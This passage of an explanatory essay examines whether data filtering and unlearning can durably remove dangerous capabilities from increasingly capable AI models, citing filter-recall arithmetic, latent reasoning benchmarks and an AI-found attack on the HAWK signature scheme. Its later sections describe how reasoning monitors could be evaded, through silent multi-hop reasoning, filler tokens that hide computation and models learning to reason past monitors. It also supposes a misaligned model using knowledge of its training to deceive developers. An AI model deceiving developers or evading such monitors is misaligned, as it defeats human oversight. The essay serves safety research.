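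All these models had to answer without working through the problem in writing. Zhao and colleagues' reasoning models could write out their work, and the "no hint" column of the results shows how often they rediscovered a missing algorithm. They often recovered simple ones. But for 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models succeeded in any of the 128 attempts per algorithm, although the two reasoning models had solved almost all the problems before unlearning. Feedback on failed attempts raised the success rate but didn't help the models recover any additional algorithms. Unlearning may also have left traces of the algorithms in the weights, so some of the successes could be partly memory. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what these models could reinvent.

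A model that never saw the material avoids that problem. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They then showed it example Python programs and asked it to write new ones. Its correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. For instance, it turned an encoding function into a decoding one by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models of this kind improved slowly but steadily with size. Talkie is nowhere near the level needed for a harder test that Levine and colleagues cite. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

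Models sometimes appear to reason when they are actually remembering. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a 20-billion-parameter model to pick which of two theories reinterpreted an existing one, as Einstein's relativity did with Lorentz's. The model was right 87% of the time when the names were visible, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when they were disguised. Even then, it recognised relativity every time from the algebra. The test used only five episodes, but it suggests checking whether a model that seems to derive something could have read it instead.

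Re-derivation is a limited threat from models of this size, but it is harder to dismiss for a superintelligent system. People invented all 20 of those algorithms, and a system better than the best human researchers could presumably reinvent them. It would still need measurements to learn facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, which could mean running a laboratory or persuading someone else to run one.

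### Learning from a few documents

The third argument is about efficiency:

1. A filter misses some documents, and anyone with the weights can supply more through fine-tuning.
2. A more capable model may need fewer documents to learn a subject.
3. Therefore, a filter that keeps today's models ignorant may not work on a better learner.

Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus teach the forget domain, and a model has to train on n of them to become useful at it. To leave fewer than n documents, the filter needs a recall above

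1 − n ÷ 10,000

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 harmful documents. If a model needs 1,000 of them to learn an unwanted capability, the filter has to catch more than 90% to prevent it. If the model needs only 100, the filter has to catch more than 99%, and if it needs only 10, more than 99.9%. A filter with 98% recall, which EleutherAI's blocklist achieved in testing, would leave 200 documents, enough for the model that needs 100 but not for the one that needs 1,000. Raising recall further would mean deleting more harmless text.

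A good graduate student can learn a technique from a single review article, and a superintelligent system should do at least as well. The calculation probably overstates the danger somewhat, because the documents a filter misses often mention the subject only indirectly and teach less than a review article would.

The language model talkie shows how much a filter can miss. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents containing anachronisms, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters still knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version knows some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Nobody knows how many documents it learned this from, so talkie is better evidence that filters miss documents than that models can learn from very few.

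*Nothing from Something* (2026) tests something closer to the second premise. The researchers left the number zero out of the training data of models the size of GPT-2, which then struggled to understand it. When the researchers supplied a few examples of zero, models already trained on ordinary language needed about half as many as the other models to reach the same accuracy. General knowledge, which developers want to keep, therefore made the missing idea easier to learn.

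According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford raised the same worry about their own method. Learning more from each example would also make deliberate fine-tuning cheaper, and each of the attacks in earlier sections already cost less than $100 in chip time.

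### When there is no document to delete

Each argument so far assumes that the developer knows what to remove. A superintelligent system might be dangerous because of abilities that no list of topics covers:

1. Filtering, gradient routing and unlearning all need examples of the unwanted capability, or at least a way to recognise it.
2. Planning, persuasion and invention grow out of general competence, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them without any document that teaches them.
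3. Nobody can collect examples of a danger that nobody has conceived.
4. Therefore, these methods can't target some of the capabilities that would matter most.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model trained to finish long software projects may get better at planning in general, through strategies that appear in none of its pretraining text. The developer could leave out tasks that directly reward manipulating people, but can't avoid training the model to plan, because planning is useful for almost every job customers want done.

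The training data still has some influence on how inventive a model is. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found that models from two families made more discoveries when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A developer might be able to make a model less inventive by lowering that share, but this would presumably also make the model worse at discovering medicines.

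Unsafe abilities might also emerge from documents that a filter has correctly approved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an unanswered question and says no practical theory predicts which abilities will emerge in leading models. Barez and colleagues add that removing one route to a harmful result could lead a model to find another, which the developer might not have thought to test.

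Another proposed use of unlearning is to remove what a model knows about its own situation, such as how its developers train and evaluate it. A misaligned model could use that knowledge to deceive its developers. There are at least documents containing this knowledge that developers can delete, but a superintelligent system might work out much of it from the prompts it receives, the tools it has and the kinds of answer that earn a reward. It would then recover the capability without an attacker's help.

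### Claude's attack on HAWK

An AI model has already found a previously undocumented attack on a security system. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) explains how Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the claimed sender. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US government standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

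HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they had not shown whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that anyone could find. Several copies of Claude worked on this together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack worked. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

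For a small version of HAWK, the expected cost of recovering the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, which makes the attack about 67 million times cheaper:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, and no product used it, so the attack harmed nobody. The same ability could do serious damage if used against a scheme that banks or governments rely on.

A developer could not have filtered descriptions of this attack out of the training data because none existed. Removing the knowledge the attack drew on would have meant removing research on lattices and probably a good deal of ordinary mathematics. The people who design and test such schemes need the same knowledge, and Anthropic presents the discovery as an example of how AI can find weak designs before anyone uses them.

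The case doesn't show that filtering would have failed, because Anthropic did not compare Mythos Preview with a version trained without cryptography. The model reviewed the published research extensively before it found the attack, so nobody can say how much of the attack came from its memory, its reading or its reasoning. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography also gave it occasional guidance, mostly on managing the project. A filtered model with the same papers might have taken longer or never succeeded.

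Cryptography also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can run an attack and check whether it works. Some cryptographic results are harder to check, though. Claude also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It found the method in a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In biology, checking an idea often means growing something in a laboratory, which is slower and harder to hide. The HAWK result is therefore good evidence that models can discover harmful things, but weak evidence about how quickly they could do so in other fields.

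### The gap grows, but so does the model

The best evidence against these arguments is that filtering has so far worked better on larger models. Studies of medical text, modular networks and viral proteins all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. If general competence could easily make up for missing data, the gap should have narrowed as the models became more competent. The studies came from several groups using different methods, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment.

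However, the evidence only covers models up to about 5 billion parameters, and none of them used tools or reasoned at length, so they could not look anything up and had little ability to work things out. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably answer a question that required two silent steps of reasoning, even though the prompt stated all the facts. Smaller models would probably also be poor at silently inferring a missing subject, so the trend in the filtering studies can't show what happens once a model is good at it.

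*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites one study that found filtering ineffective in a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI has not said how much text it removed, so the cause could be the size of the model, a weak filter or something else.

A filtered model can still become harmful even if the gap between it and an unfiltered model widens. The filtered protein models fell further behind as they grew, but they still got better at predicting viral mutations. If a capability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, a filtered model may eventually reach that level, though later than an unfiltered one.

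### How much time a filter might buy

Compute slowdown gives a rough idea of the delay. If the computation used to train leading models grows by the same factor every year, then

delay in years = ln(slowdown) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If training computation quadruples each year, Rathi and Radford's 30-fold slowdown from document filtering would mean a delay of about 2.5 years, and their 7,000-fold slowdown from token removal would mean about 6.4 years. These figures are only illustrative. The slowdowns are based on how well small models predict medical text. Better training methods would shorten the delay, and giving a model a search engine might eliminate it. But the slowdown also grew with model size, which would lengthen the delay.

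Even two years could matter a great deal, because vaccine makers, software companies and safety researchers could use the time to prepare, and a developer could test stronger safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by six to twelve months. Developers of open-weight models can therefore learn from dangers that appear in closed models first, and filter for them in the next release. This partly answers the objection that nobody can list unknown dangers, but only for dangers that somebody notices in time.

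### Reasoning that a monitor can read

A model that has learned a fact can state it in a few words, while one that hasn't may have to write pages of reasoning or search for sources, and a monitor can read that work and stop it. On this view, a filter only has to make recovering the capability slow and conspicuous, not impossible.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments without hints, the version of Qwen3 that reasons at length recovered missing algorithms more than four times as often as the version that does not. In one successful run, it took 11 rounds to reach something like Dijkstra's algorithm, which would have given a monitor many chances to notice. Researchers have also begun to apply unlearning to written reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026), for example, defines successful unlearning as removing the forgotten information from a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

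But models are getting better at reasoning silently. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. They had to answer immediately, without writing out the steps:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
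| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they seem to give the network more room to compute. A monitor reading the transcript would see only a question, a list of numbers and an answer. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and had to use a workaround, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning sometimes inflated the scores.

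All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Designing something dangerous would presumably take far more than four steps, so visible reasoning is still a useful safeguard against today's models. It may not be against a superintelligent system.

Monitoring reasoning has other limits. A fact that a model infers during training, like the identity of City 50337, is already in the weights before deployment, so there may be no reasoning to read. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the monitor off. If the developer of a hosted model uses the monitor's verdicts in training, the model may learn to reason in ways that the monitor misses. Using the monitor only to stop suspicious reasoning does not teach the model to do this.

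### Facts with few connections

Some knowledge may stay removable even from a very capable model. A model can't deduce a stranger's birthday or a random password, because these facts don't follow from anything else. In Wang and colleagues' terms, they have no supporting chains to cut. A developer who deletes every copy of such a fact has removed it, unless the model can look it up or find it by experiment.

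A filter is more durable when the facts it removes have few connections to other knowledge, and even a narrow subject can have many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering whole fields of science or engineering seems to produce durable safeguards, while filtering niche scientific topics does not. That makes sense if a model can fill in a niche topic from many closely related ones. A filter is therefore most likely to last when the danger depends on arbitrary details that have never become public, and least likely when it depends on a principle that a good scientist could work out.

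In autumn 2026, O'Brien, whose study did much to make the case for filtering, warned that aggressive filtering might work for a while against dangerous knowledge in general but would not hold up as models became more capable. He thinks a robust safeguard for open-weight models has to prevent them from learning such knowledge and from reasoning about it when someone puts it in the prompt. He believes this will take new science, not larger versions of current methods, and he urged open-weight developers to start investing in it immediately.
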